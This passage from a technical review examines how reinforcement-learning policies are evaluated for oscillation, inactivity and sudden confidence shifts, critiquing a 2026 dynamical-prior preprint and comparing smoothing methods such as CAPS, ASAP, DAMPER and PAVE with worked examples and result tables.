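With $k = 1$ and $L = 9$, for instance, this happens when the rare mode makes up less than 10% of episodes. The theorem doesn't establish how often real training meets the condition.

Galozy's small experiments show how return can hide the loss. In a grid world, an agent could take a detour to learn which of two goals held the reward. A policy that skipped the detour and always went to the more common goal had a distance of 0 and a high return while that goal was right 90% of the time. Its return fell sharply when the odds reversed, while the policy that took the detour kept its return. The shortcut might even score higher at first. For example, if the right goal were worth 1 and the detour subtracted 0.15, the shortcut would average 0.90 and the policy that took the detour 0.85. After the reversal, they would average 0.10 and 0.85.

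In a second experiment, networks with memory first learned to distinguish two equally common modes and then continued training with one mode more common. Over ten seeds, the final distance averaged 1.94 when the common mode made up 60% of episodes, 1.74 at 95% and 1.37 at 98%. Return in the common conditions stayed near its maximum at 98% but fell when Galozy reversed the odds. Larger networks did no better. The evidence for a decline is reasonable at 98%, where the standard error is 0.24, and weak at 96.5%, where the average was 1.52 with a standard error of 0.45. The later training also included a penalty on large network weights and a bonus for randomness. Both could weaken a distinction that training rarely reinforces, so optimizing for reward may not have been the only cause of the decline.

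### Rare bursts and unlucky runs

An average over episodes can make a dangerous policy appear to oscillate only slightly. Suppose one policy switches at 1% of steps in each of 100 equally long episodes, while another never switches in 99 of them and switches at every step in the last. Both have an average action oscillation ratio of 0.01.

Episode length can also distort the ratio. Chen and colleagues compute it within each episode and then average over 20 episodes, which gives short and long episodes equal weight. If an agent switches 5 times in a 10-step episode and 10 times in a 1,000-step episode, the average ratio is about 0.26, though only 1.5% of all steps contain a switch. Both figures are correct, so researchers have to specify which one they report.

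Finance has a standard tool for rare bad outcomes, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)]$$

where $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of cases fall below. Chan and colleagues apply it to performance, along with the *interquartile range* (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This gives six measures:

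| Where performance varies | Width of the variation | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of the changes in performance, within a sliding window | CVaR of short-term drops, and of drops from the best level so far |
| Between training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR across runs |
| Between episodes of one trained policy | IQR across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

A policy can look consistent by a measure in one column and risky by a measure in the other. If its return is 100 in 95 episodes and 20 in the other five, its mean is 96 and its IQR is 0, but its CVaR for the worst 5% is 20.

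Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs each and 30 episodes from every final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on both measures of the trained policies' reliability. This supports the suspicion that a good typical score can hide problems. But all these measures use only returns, so the results aren't evidence of temporal incoherence.

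An evaluator can also apply the same idea to switching, where the worst episodes are those with the *highest* ratios. For the two policies with an average ratio of 0.01, the mean over the worst 5% of episodes is 0.01 for the steady policy and 0.20 for the policy with the burst. Detecting a burst within a long episode requires a measure over a shorter window, such as the highest ratio in any 20 consecutive steps.

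These statistics need enough episodes to catch rare faults. Ko and colleagues, whose evaluation is typical of current work on smooth control, run ten episodes for each of five seeds. If a fault appears in one episode in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that none of the fifty episodes contains it. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used an evaluation better suited to detecting rare faults. They trained agents to protect simulated computer networks, with 25 runs per condition and 1,000 evaluation episodes for the final policies, and reported the worst 5%. They also found that the reward was a flawed score because the simulators computed it at the end of each step. If an attacker took over a machine and the defender restored it within the same step, the reward didn't reflect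 the attack. They instead scored agents by the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step. Because this score doesn't depend on the training reward, it allows a fair comparison between agents trained on different rewards. By this score, the agents that did best on average in one of the two simulators were trained with a very simple reward of +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were.

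One of their adapted measures compares the spread between runs across different rewards. It subtracts the mean from each run's performance and divides by the standard deviation before taking the interquartile range (IQR). If the standard deviation comes from those same runs, the division removes the spread that the measure should capture and leaves only the shape of the distribution.

*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on the measures of Chan and colleagues, combining them with measures designed for epidemic control. The combined ranking of algorithms closely matched the ranking from the epidemic measures alone. The paper presents this as a reason for confidence, but some agreement was inevitable because the combined ranking includes the epidemic measures.

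### Reliability measures for language-model agents

Measures used to evaluate language-model agents can mislead in the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and applies them to 15 models with five runs per task. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency $\hat{p}$, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, which is 0 if the model succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The measure is independent of success by design and, like the zero crossings of series B, misleads only when read without the success rate.

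One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. Models were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order in which they took them. Both measures compare whole runs with each other, so an agent that went back and forth between the same two web pages in every run would score perfectly.

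Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a high average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about serious failures and argues that evaluators should measure how a task unfolds as well as its result. It adds recoverability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. An oscillation that the agent corrects after three steps is a smaller problem than one that continues until someone intervenes.

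### A minimum report

Five numbers would let a reader catch most of the errors described here:

| Report | How to measure it | Details to give |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Average over evaluation episodes | Discounting, and a common outcome score if the policies had different rewards |
| Do-nothing baseline | Return of an always-passive policy on the same episodes | Which action counts as passive |
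| Switching | Action oscillation ratio for discrete actions; $Sm$ or high-frequency share, with action size, for continuous ones | Greedy or sampled actions, decisions per second, scaling of the signal |
| Responsiveness | Change in action probabilities between weak and strong evidence | What changed, what stayed fixed, and what a good policy would do |
| Spread | Variation between seeds, and the worst 5% of episodes for both return and switching | Number of seeds and episodes |

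A return close to the do-nothing baseline may come from a policy that has learned to do nothing. Switching and responsiveness together are the most useful measures for telling the patterns apart. Low switching is a good sign if the policy responds to strong evidence and a warning if it doesn't. High switching with a good return and strong responsiveness may be harmless jitter between equally good actions or correct tracking of a situation that keeps changing. To tell which, an evaluator has to check the episodes to see whether the evidence changed when the action did.

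## What did the 2026 experiment on dynamical priors show?

Subaharan, an independent researcher, introduced the grouping of confidence jumps, oscillation and inactivity in an April 2026 preprint reporting a small experiment. Subaharan trained one network on reward alone and another of the same kind with an extra loss that pulls its action probabilities towards a slowly changing external variable. The rule that updates this variable is called the *dynamical prior*.

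With the prior, the policy crossed 0.5 less often in one environment and more often in the other two, and its largest one-step change in confidence grew in all three. Subaharan argues that the reward-only policies had often looked steady because they barely responded. That may well be right, but the preprint reports no returns, and the network lacks the memory it would need to reproduce the prior's main features.

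### Accumulating evidence and sticking to a decision

The prior combines two ideas from the study of biological decisions. One is *evidence accumulation*, in which a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence over time and commits when the total is large enough. Subaharan cites recordings of neurons whose activity ramps up before a choice.

The gauge task from the first section shows why adding up readings helps. If we ignore the small chance of a new rise at each step, a reading $x$ adds $20(x - 0.5)$ to the logarithm of the odds that the rise has happened. A stray reading of 0.52 adds only 0.4. None of the four readings after the rise (0.62, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.60) is decisive alone, but together they add 8.8, which multiplies the odds by about 6,600.

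The other idea is *hysteresis*, which means that the response to an input depends on what came before it. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. The gap between the two thresholds stops small fluctuations around 20 degrees from switching the heating on and off.

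Both ideas need memory, because an accumulator has to store its total and a thermostat with two thresholds has to store whether the heating is on. *Incorporating a cognitive model for evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and Tiganj, 2024) adds an accumulator to the agent, whereas Subaharan put one into the training loss and left the agent as it was.

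### How Subaharan trained the policies

The three environments are called Drift, Threshold Hover and Decision Window, and an episode in each lasts 100 steps. At every step, the network receives the current signal and outputs a probability of acting. It keeps no record of earlier signals.

The baseline is REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. It changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

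$$G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the signal, $a_t$ the action and $G_t$ the return that followed. Actions that came before a high return become more likely.

The second version, Dynamical Prior Reinforcement Learning (DP-RL), adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{REINFORCE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$$

The added term grows as the policy's probability of acting, $p_t$, moves away from the prior's state, $z_t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both versions use the same reward, environment and network. Subaharan trained each policy for 800 episodes, then measured its behaviour over 40 evaluation episodes.

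Subaharan also used the same parameters for the prior in all three environments. According to the preprint, moderate changes to these parameters did not qualitatively alter the effects.

### Five steps of a state with momentum

The prior's state $z$ has a velocity $v$, so it builds up speed and resists sudden reversals. In the preprint's equations, $z$ and $v$ each depend on the other's value at the same step, so an implementer has to choose which to update first.

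An earlier preprint offers a guide. In January 2026, Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, used a similar state to stop a chatbot's mood from changing abruptly between turns. The order there is explicit, with the velocity first and then the state:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + (1-\mu)(x_t - z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + v_{t+1}$$

The symbols are those of the April preprint, and the constant $\mu$ sets the inertia. In the table, $\mu = 0.8$, one of the January values, and the system starts at rest with the input held at 1. The table illustrates this kind of system but does not reconstruct the April one. The last column shows the state if both updates use the old values.

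| Step | Velocity, updated first | State, velocity first | State, both from old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.39 | 1.45 |

The state responds gradually, as intended, but by step 4 it has overshot the input. If the velocity is updated first, the state swings around 1 and eventually settles, because the swings shrink by about 11% per step. If both updates use the old values, the swings never shrink, and the state keeps moving between roughly 0 and 2.

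Even in the better order, the January equations produce oscillation for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1. A prior meant to discourage oscillation can therefore oscillate itself unless its designer adds enough damping.

More inertia also makes the state slower to respond. In the January experiment, a scripted conversation of 25 turns became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The chatbot's mood score became positive again in all five runs with $\mu = 0.8$, but stayed negative to the end in all five with $\mu = 0.95$. A full swing with $\mu = 0.95$ takes about 28 turns, which is longer than the conversation and consistent with this result.

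The January preprint calls this path dependence hysteresis, but unlike a thermostat's, it fades if the input stays fixed. The state gradually settles at the input wherever it started, whereas a thermostat at a steady 20 degrees stays on or off indefinitely.

### What changed when Subaharan added the prior

| Measure | REINFORCE | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings of 0.5 per episode, Drift | 5.35 | 1.63 |
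| Crossings of 0.5 per episode, other two environments | 0 in both | 2.3 in one, 1.75 in the other |
| Largest one-step change in probability | Lower in all three | Higher in all three |
| Return | Not reported | Not reported |

Drift is the only environment where the prior reduced oscillation. Even there, the baseline did not oscillate much. The probability can cross 0.5 at 99 points in a 100-step episode, and the baseline's 5.35 crossings are about 5% of those.

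In Threshold Hover and Decision Window, the policies trained with the prior were more variable than the baseline. Subaharan interprets this as an improvement, because those policies responded to the signal, whereas the baseline kept its probabilities nearly constant and avoided committing to a decision. Subaharan therefore rejects treating fewer crossings as better, a measure by which the baseline looks perfect.

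This is the most useful idea in the preprint, and part of it can be shown without an experiment. A constant output never crosses 0.5 or jumps, so it always scores perfectly on both measures. But these measures can't show that the more variable policies were better either, because a policy that reacts to noise also crosses 0.5 and makes larger jumps.

### Did the baseline earn a high reward?

The preprint opens by claiming that a policy can perform well while showing any of the three faults. Demonstrating this would require evidence of both the fault and a high return, but the preprint doesn't report a return for either agent.

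In the two environments where the baseline never crossed 0.5, its greedy version always takes the same action. If that action is the passive one, as Subaharan's description implies, high reward could have hidden the inactivity only if doing nothing scores well in these environments. If doing nothing scores poorly, which is also consistent with the published numbers, the baseline failed to learn the task in 800 episodes.

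The evidence for the individual faults is also uneven. The baseline oscillated somewhat in Drift and seems to have been inactive in the other two environments. But it showed no abrupt confidence shifts, and the policies trained with the prior made larger jumps in every environment. Some of those jumps may have been correct responses to strong evidence. Even so, the results don't support the claim that training on reward produces abrupt shifts and that the prior removes them.

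The number of training seeds is missing too. There may have been only one policy per condition, since multiplying the averages by 40 gives 214, 65, 92 and 70 crossings, all whole numbers after allowing for rounding. This is only weak evidence, because averages over several policies could give the same result by chance. But if there was only one policy per condition, a single unlucky run could explain why the baseline never crossed 0.5.

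Subaharan also argues that generic smoothing can't explain the results. A penalty on changes favours constant outputs, so it is unlikely to have raised crossings from 0 to 2.3. But the preprint does not compare the prior with any ordinary smoothing method, and smoothing might have worked just as well in Drift, where crossings fell. Even if smoothing were ruled out, a simpler possible explanation would remain, which is that the prior specified when the network should act.

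### Why a memoryless policy cannot carry hysteresis

The argument in this part is an analysis of the preprint's equations, and Subaharan does not make it.

The network's only input is the current signal, so equal signals always produce equal probabilities. Suppose the signal passes through 0.5 once on the way up, when the prior's state is 0.2, and once on the way down, when the state is 0.8. The network can't reproduce this difference, which is the hysteresis. If the two cases are equally common and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the prior's state, its best output is 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.09 each time, however long it trains.

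In general, let $m(x)$ be the average of the prior's state over all the moments when the signal is $x$. For a policy that outputs $p(x)$, the squared loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - m(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(z - m(x))^2\big]$$

Training can't affect the second part, because it doesn't contain $p$. The first part is smallest when $p(x) = m(x)$. So as long as the prior's state depends only on the signal, a prior with momentum and hysteresis trains the network, on average, in the same way as a fixed curve that assigns a probability to each signal.

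Research on imitation learning, in which a student policy copies a teacher, has shown the same thing. The prior is in effect a teacher with memory, and the network is a student without it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student that can't see everything its teacher sees learns the teacher's average behaviour given what the student does see. The proof uses cross-entropy, another common loss, so the conclusion doesn't depend on squaring the difference. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) adds that some loss must remain whenever the teacher acts differently in situations that look identical to the student.

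Averaging can turn a steady teacher into an unsteady student. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher has access to the goal's location and goes straight there. The student observes only nearby cells. Because the teacher goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, the student learns to go left or right with equal probability at every step, so its consecutive sampled actions differ half the time.

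This also makes the student slower to reach the goal. If the goal is 10 cells away and the student can see one cell ahead, it needs an average of about 91 steps, compared with 19 for walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there. Copying a good decision process without the information behind it can therefore reduce the return, which is another reason to want the returns from Subaharan's experiment.

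Adding the reward term may pull the policy away from the average curve, but it doesn't restore the hysteresis, because the policy still depends only on the current signal. In the January preprint, Subaharan likewise describes the control condition, in which the chatbot kept no state between turns, as having zero hysteresis "by construction".

The trained policy therefore can't accumulate evidence either, although Subaharan describes its variability as active evidence accumulation. When the signal rises steadily, the policy can appear to accumulate evidence because its probability rises too. But this would happen with any policy whose probability increases with the signal, with or without a dynamical prior.

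Subaharan also suggests that the baseline sometimes relied on a timing strategy, but this explanation has the same problem. A network whose only input is the signal has no direct information about whether it is at step 5 or step 95. A signal that rises with time can serve as a clock, but the network is then just responding to the signal. A constant probability of acting is a poor substitute for a timing strategy. At 0.02 per step, the first action comes at step 50 on average in a long enough episode, but it falls between steps 45 and 55 only about 8% of the time.

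### What could have changed the number of crossings?

If the probability of acting rises with the signal, it crosses 0.5 exactly when the signal crosses one particular level. Moving that level changes the number of crossings, but the number stays the same if the curve only gets steeper or flatter on either side of it.

In an invented example, a signal climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. If a policy favors acting above 0.5, the signal crosses that threshold about 5.7 times per episode, because noise carries it back and forth as it climbs past. If the threshold is 1.02, just beyond the top of the climb, the signal crosses it only about 1.9 times. This reduction is close to the improvement in Drift, but the second policy is worse if the agent should start acting halfway up, because it is passive for nearly the whole episode.

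A fall in crossings from 5.35 to 1.63 doesn't show that a policy has become more decisive, though the real policies may have changed in a more useful way.

The prior probably caused the larger one-step changes by making the policies' response curves steeper. In a memoryless policy, the change in probability between two steps depends on how far the signal moved and how steep the curve is over that range. Steeper curves would have made the nearly constant policies responsive, as Subaharan believes, but also more sensitive to noise.

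### Hysteresis that a policy can actually carry

A policy needs very little memory for hysteresis. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) added a single stored variable, $q$, which is either 0 or 1.

They start from a problem that standard training can create. A vehicle has to steer around an obstacle, and left and right are equally good. A trained policy steers left from one side of the centre line and right from the other. Close to the line, small errors in the measured position make it alternate between the two until the vehicle hits the obstacle. In their simulations, a vehicle controlled by a DQN-trained policy crashed this way when it started on the line. In a second task, a PPO-trained policy had to move a point around a circle to a target, and the point got stuck on the side opposite the target, where both routes are equally long.

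Their remedy divides the space into two regions that overlap around the critical points, and trains one policy for each region. The variable $q$ records which policy is in control, and changes only when the system leaves that policy's region. In the circle task, one region covers angles from 0 to $1.13\pi$ and the other from $0.87\pi$ to $2\pi$. At $0.9\pi$, the agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise depending on $q$. A memoryless policy can't do this, because it always gives the same response at the same angle.

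With the same noise, the new controllers steered past the obstacle and reached the target on the circle. The overlap has to be wider than the expected noise, so the designer must have some idea of how large the noise is. The evidence is a few simulated paths in two simple tasks, and de Priester and colleagues report no returns. They do show that the stored variable matters, since changing only $q$ led to different directions from the same starting position.

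Their vehicle example also shows when oscillation becomes harmful. Going left and going right are equally valuable from the centre line, but alternating between them is much worse than choosing either one.

### A rerun that would settle more

There are no known replies to the April preprint or replications of it. ScienceToStartup (2026), a website that indexes new papers, lists no citing papers or public discussion, but it last checked the same month the preprint appeared. Its page mentions a public code repository in one place and says in another that none was found.

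The environments are small enough that a rerun would take little compute. It would first add the returns of both agents and of a policy that never acts. If the baseline gets close to the best possible return while ignoring the signal, Subaharan's central claim holds in these environments. If it scores far below a responsive policy, ordinary evaluation would have revealed the fault. Using at least ten training seeds per condition would show whether REINFORCE regularly becomes inactive here or did so once.

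Another comparison would replace the moving state $z_t$ with the fixed curve $m(x_t)$. According to the analysis above, a memoryless policy should learn the same behaviour from both, apart from random variation. If it did, the prior's momentum and hysteresis would have contributed nothing beyond the curve's shape. The comparison should also include an ordinary smoothing penalty, especially in Drift.

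Testing whether a dynamical prior can teach hysteresis requires a network with memory. An evaluator could bring the signal to the same value from above and from below, then compare the probabilities of acting. The original network has no memory, so it must output the same probability both times. A network with memory might learn to output different probabilities, and its return would show whether the difference improved performance.

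## Which training methods make policies steadier, and what do they cost?

Subaharan's dynamical prior is one of many training methods that aim to steady a policy. Others change the reward, the policy's loss, the critic or how the policy picks its actions. Engineers can also filter the actions after training. Most of these methods reduce switching, but their effect on return is much less certain. It varies by task, and two groups that tested the same methods on the same task found opposite effects.

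### A penalty in the reward

The most direct method is to subtract a small amount from the reward whenever the agent changes its action. Chen and colleagues trained driving agents with a penalty of 0.05 per change and evaluated them without it. On a two-way road, where the agent has to overtake other cars, the penalty reduced switching for all three algorithms they tried. At an intersection the penalty backfired, and they suspect it distorted the sparse reward there and trapped the agents in a poor strategy.

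A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose crossing safely earns a reward of 1 and a useful manoeuvre takes two switches, one to start it and one to end it. The penalty for the two switches is 0.10, so the manoeuvre raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a safe crossing by more than 10 percentage points. A skilled driver might gain 50 points from it, but a beginner might gain only 5. The beginner therefore learns to avoid the manoeuvre and never becomes skilled at it, which is also how inactive policies arise.

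The penalty also makes the reward depend on the previous action. If the agent doesn't observe that action, the same choice in the same state sometimes lowers the reward by 0.05 and sometimes doesn't, and the critic can only learn the average.

### CAPS and the drone flights

CAPS puts the penalty in the policy's training objective instead, so the critic doesn't have to learn it. If $J$ is what the algorithm already maximises, CAPS maximises

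$$J - \lambda_T\,\big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\big\| - \lambda_S\,\big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t)\big\|, \qquad \bar{s}_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t, \sigma)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action that the network outputs in state $s$. The temporal penalty, with weight $\lambda_T$, is the distance between the actions for two consecutive states. The spatial penalty, with weight $\lambda_S$, is the distance between the actions for a state and a copy of it with random noise. The noise represents sensor errors and differences between the simulator and the real machine.

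CAPS always lowered the smoothness score on simulated benchmarks, but its effects on return were mixed. Mysore and colleagues also tested it on a real quadrotor drone, where the controller has to match the rotation rates a pilot commands. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with an elaborate reward for smooth control, and with a PID controller, a classical non-learning method that computes each correction from the current error, its running total and its rate of change.

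| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Sm × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% but raised the tracking error by 79%. The flight results give tracking error rather than return. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight.

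The PID row is the best evidence that Neuroflight's oscillation wasted power. PID tracked slightly better than Neuroflight with about a third of the current. PID also tracked much better than CAPS, so an engineer who cared mainly about accuracy might have kept the classical controller.

The comparison with Neuroflight doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the CAPS agents also had a simpler reward, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust. The Neuroflight figures come from the best agent its developers had trained, whereas the CAPS figures are averages over ten training runs. CAPS was also more consistent, since all ten of its agents were fit to fly and most Neuroflight agents were not.

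The temporal and spatial penalties seem to work better together. With only the temporal penalty, Sm was about twenty times higher in real flight than in simulation. With only the spatial penalty, the drone followed the pilot poorly. With both, Sm was about eight times higher in flight than in simulation, and the tracking error hardly changed (9.26 in simulation and 9.28 in flight).

### Which changes does a penalty discourage?

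Newer methods differ in how they measure a change of action. Suppose that an action starts at 0. It might jump to 1 and stay there, climb to 1 in ten equal steps, or jump to 1 for a single step and return to 0. Three temporal penalties, summed over the sequence and before any weighting, come to:

| Temporal penalty | Jump | Gradual climb | Brief spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS (distance) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
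| DAMPER (squared distance) | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| ASAP (scaled second difference) | 3.4 | 2.0 | Extremely large |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each method has its own weights. CAPS penalises a jump and a climb equally, whereas a squared penalty gives the climb a tenth of the penalty it gives the jump. The squared penalty therefore favours slow reactions even when the evidence warrants a fast one, as in the gauge task.

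ASAP, from Kwak and Hwang, takes its temporal penalty from an earlier method called Grad-CAPS. If $d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ is the change of action at step $t$, the penalty is

$$L_T = \left(\frac{d_{t+1} - d_t}{\tanh(d_{t+1} + d_t) + \epsilon}\right)^2$$

The numerator is zero when the action climbs steadily. When the action returns to where it was two steps earlier, the denominator is close to zero because $\epsilon$ is tiny, so the penalty for zigzags is very large. Of the three penalties, this one best separates oscillation from a single decisive change.

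ASAP also changes the spatial penalty. CAPS compares a state with artificially noisy copies, some of which could never occur. Kwak and Hwang instead treat two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. They give the network a second output, which predicts the next action from the previous state. One penalty trains the prediction to match the action, and another pulls the action towards the prediction.

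This pull is strongest when something unexpected happens. If an obstacle appears without warning at one step in ten and calls for an action of 1, while the right action is otherwise 0, the best prediction is 0.1. The squared penalty is then 0.01 when no obstacle appears and 0.81 when one does, so the method penalizes the policy most for reacting to the obstacle. Kwak and Hwang similarly suspect that a small loss of return on Hopper comes from too much smoothing where rapid changes are needed.

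Their main results are nevertheless good. Each cell gives the return, with the smoothness score in brackets:

| Task | PPO | PPO with ASAP | SAC | SAC with ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 172.8 (0.309) | 200.7 (0.221) | 279.2 (0.289) | 280.9 (0.185) |
| Pendulum | −169.4 (0.383) | −178.6 (0.318) | −145.6 (0.421) | −145.7 (0.338) |
| Reacher | −5.67 (0.034) | −5.44 (0.028) | −3.57 (0.051) | −3.61 (0.045) |
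| Ant | 1434 (1.497) | 2574 (1.092) | 4239 (1.715) | 4966 (1.226) |
| Hopper | 2902 (1.709) | 2691 (0.179) | 3349 (0.856) | 3448 (0.498) |
| Walker | 2654 (1.764) | 3128 (0.345) | 4476 (0.823) | 4665 (0.578) |

The score fell in all twelve comparisons, and no return fell by much relative to the variation between runs. In more realistic robot simulations, a robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm with ASAP. When an arm had to lift a cube, the smoothness score fell from 2.315 to 0.926 and the mean return barely changed (136.1 to 134.0), but the spread of returns doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing restricted exploration, so some training runs didn't learn the task properly. An engineer who trained only one policy might therefore get a bad one.

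### Smoothing the worst steps

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* revises another spatial penalty, L2C2, which compares the action in a state with the actions at random nearby points. The distance to the next state limits how far away those points can be, so the policy has to be smooth only over the range it covers in one step.

The original version did very little smoothing, for three reasons according to the paper. First, L2C2 gives nearby points more weight but measures distance by whichever state variable changed most. The largest of 100 random fractions averages 0.99, so with 100 variables nearly every point counts as distant and gets a low weight. Second, the measure of disagreement between two action distributions levels off when they are very different, which leaves almost no training signal where smoothing is most needed. Third, averaging the penalty over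 a batch directs effort to transitions that are already smooth.

The revised version changes the distance formula, replaces the disagreement measure with one that has no upper limit, and gives more weight to the roughest transitions. For example, if three transitions have penalties of 1, 1 and 4, averaging gives each a third of the influence on training, while the revised version gives 69% to the last one.

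This makes smoothing much more effective, but a rough transition isn't necessarily a fault. A robot that trips may need a sudden change of torque to catch itself, and the method would target that transition.

The paper reports a clear conflict between smoothness and reward on Ant, a task where a four-legged robot earns more by moving faster. Increasing the weight of the revised penalty made the actions smoother but lowered the return, although the robot could still walk at every setting. The original penalty caused no such conflict because it hardly smoothed the actions. On three other tasks, each tested with two algorithms, the revised penalty made the actions smoother in every case and improved performance in all but one, which was Hopper with one of the algorithms.

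### Giving return priority

DAMPER, from Ko and colleagues, uses a simple squared penalty but changes how training combines it with the ordinary objective. Training computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the ordinary policy loss and $g_T$ the gradient of the smoothing penalty. When they conflict, meaning that $g_R \cdot g_T < 0$, DAMPER removes the part of $g_T$ that opposes $g_R$:

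$$\tilde{g}_T = g_T - \frac{g_R \cdot g_T}{\|g_R\|^2}\, g_R$$

For example, let $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_T = (-0.3, 0.4)$. Their sum is $(0.7, 0.4)$, which reduces progress on the ordinary objective by 30%. DAMPER first changes $g_T$ to $(0, 0.4)$, so the sum is $(1, 0.4)$ and the progress stays at 1.

DAMPER's second adjustment strengthens penalties that are too weak to matter. At its strongest setting, it scales the smoothing gradient up to the length of $g_R$ before removing the conflicting part. In the example, this gives $(1, 0.8)$.

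Ko and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the combined direction always improves the ordinary policy loss if the critic stays fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the return will be as high as without smoothing, because the loss consists of the critic's estimates rather than the actual return, and the critic keeps changing during training. With TD3, DAMPER lowered the smoothness score from 3.061 to 0.240 on Hopper and from 1.937 to 0.346 on Walker, but the return fell on both. On LunarLander, it improved both measures, raising the return from 205.5 to 266.4 and lowering the score from 1.815 to 0.313.

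### Two tests of the same methods

Lee and colleagues and Ko and colleagues each compared several smoothing methods with TD3 on the same tasks. Ko's group built on the code from Lee's group, and both used five training seeds, so their results should be similar. Each cell gives the return, with the smoothness score in brackets.

| Method | LunarLander, Lee | LunarLander, Ko | Hopper, Lee | Hopper, Ko | Walker, Lee | Walker, Ko |
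|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 228 (1.81) | 206 (1.82) | 3056 (2.72) | 3604 (3.06) | 4834 (1.99) | 4596 (1.94) |
| CAPS | 249 (0.70) | 246 (0.63) | 3609 (1.92) | 2928 (1.73) | 4913 (1.60) | 5032 (1.87) |
| ASAP | 168 (2.06) | 246 (1.35) | 3229 (1.99) | 2581 (1.87) | 4740 (1.62) | 4880 (1.62) |
| PAVE | 265 (0.54) | 238 (0.84) | 3305 (0.95) | 3328 (1.02) | 5563 (1.27) | 4996 (1.99) |

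In both studies, all three methods reduced oscillation on Hopper, but they raised the average return in one study and lowered it in the other. Most of this disagreement comes from the baseline, TD3 without any of the three methods, whose average return differed by more than 500 between the studies. A gain or loss of a few hundred points on Hopper from five seeds is therefore very weak evidence about how smoothing affects return.

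The smoothness results are more consistent, with two exceptions. ASAP worsened both measures on LunarLander in one study and improved both in the other. PAVE, which changes the critic, greatly reduced oscillation on Walker in the study that introduced it, but not in the later one.

### Reshaping the critic

PAVE leaves the policy's loss alone and adds three penalties to the critic's. They follow from the earlier result that the best action moves a lot when the critic's peak is flat or when its slope changes quickly from state to state. The first two compare $\nabla_a Q$, the slope of the critic with respect to the action:

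$$L_1 = \big\|\nabla_a Q(s+\varepsilon, a) - \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big\|^2$$

$$L_2 = \big\|\nabla_a Q(s_{t+1}, a_t) - \nabla_a Q(s_t, a_t)\big\|^2$$

$L_1$ penalises a slope that changes when small random noise $\varepsilon$ alters the state. $L_2$ penalises a slope that changes between one step and the next for the same action. The third penalty keeps the peak from flattening:

$$L_3 = \max\big(0,\; v^\top \nabla_a^2 Q\, v + \delta\big)$$

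Here $\nabla_a^2 Q$ is the curvature, $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and $\delta$ is the target minimum for downward curvature, which Lee and colleagues set to 1.

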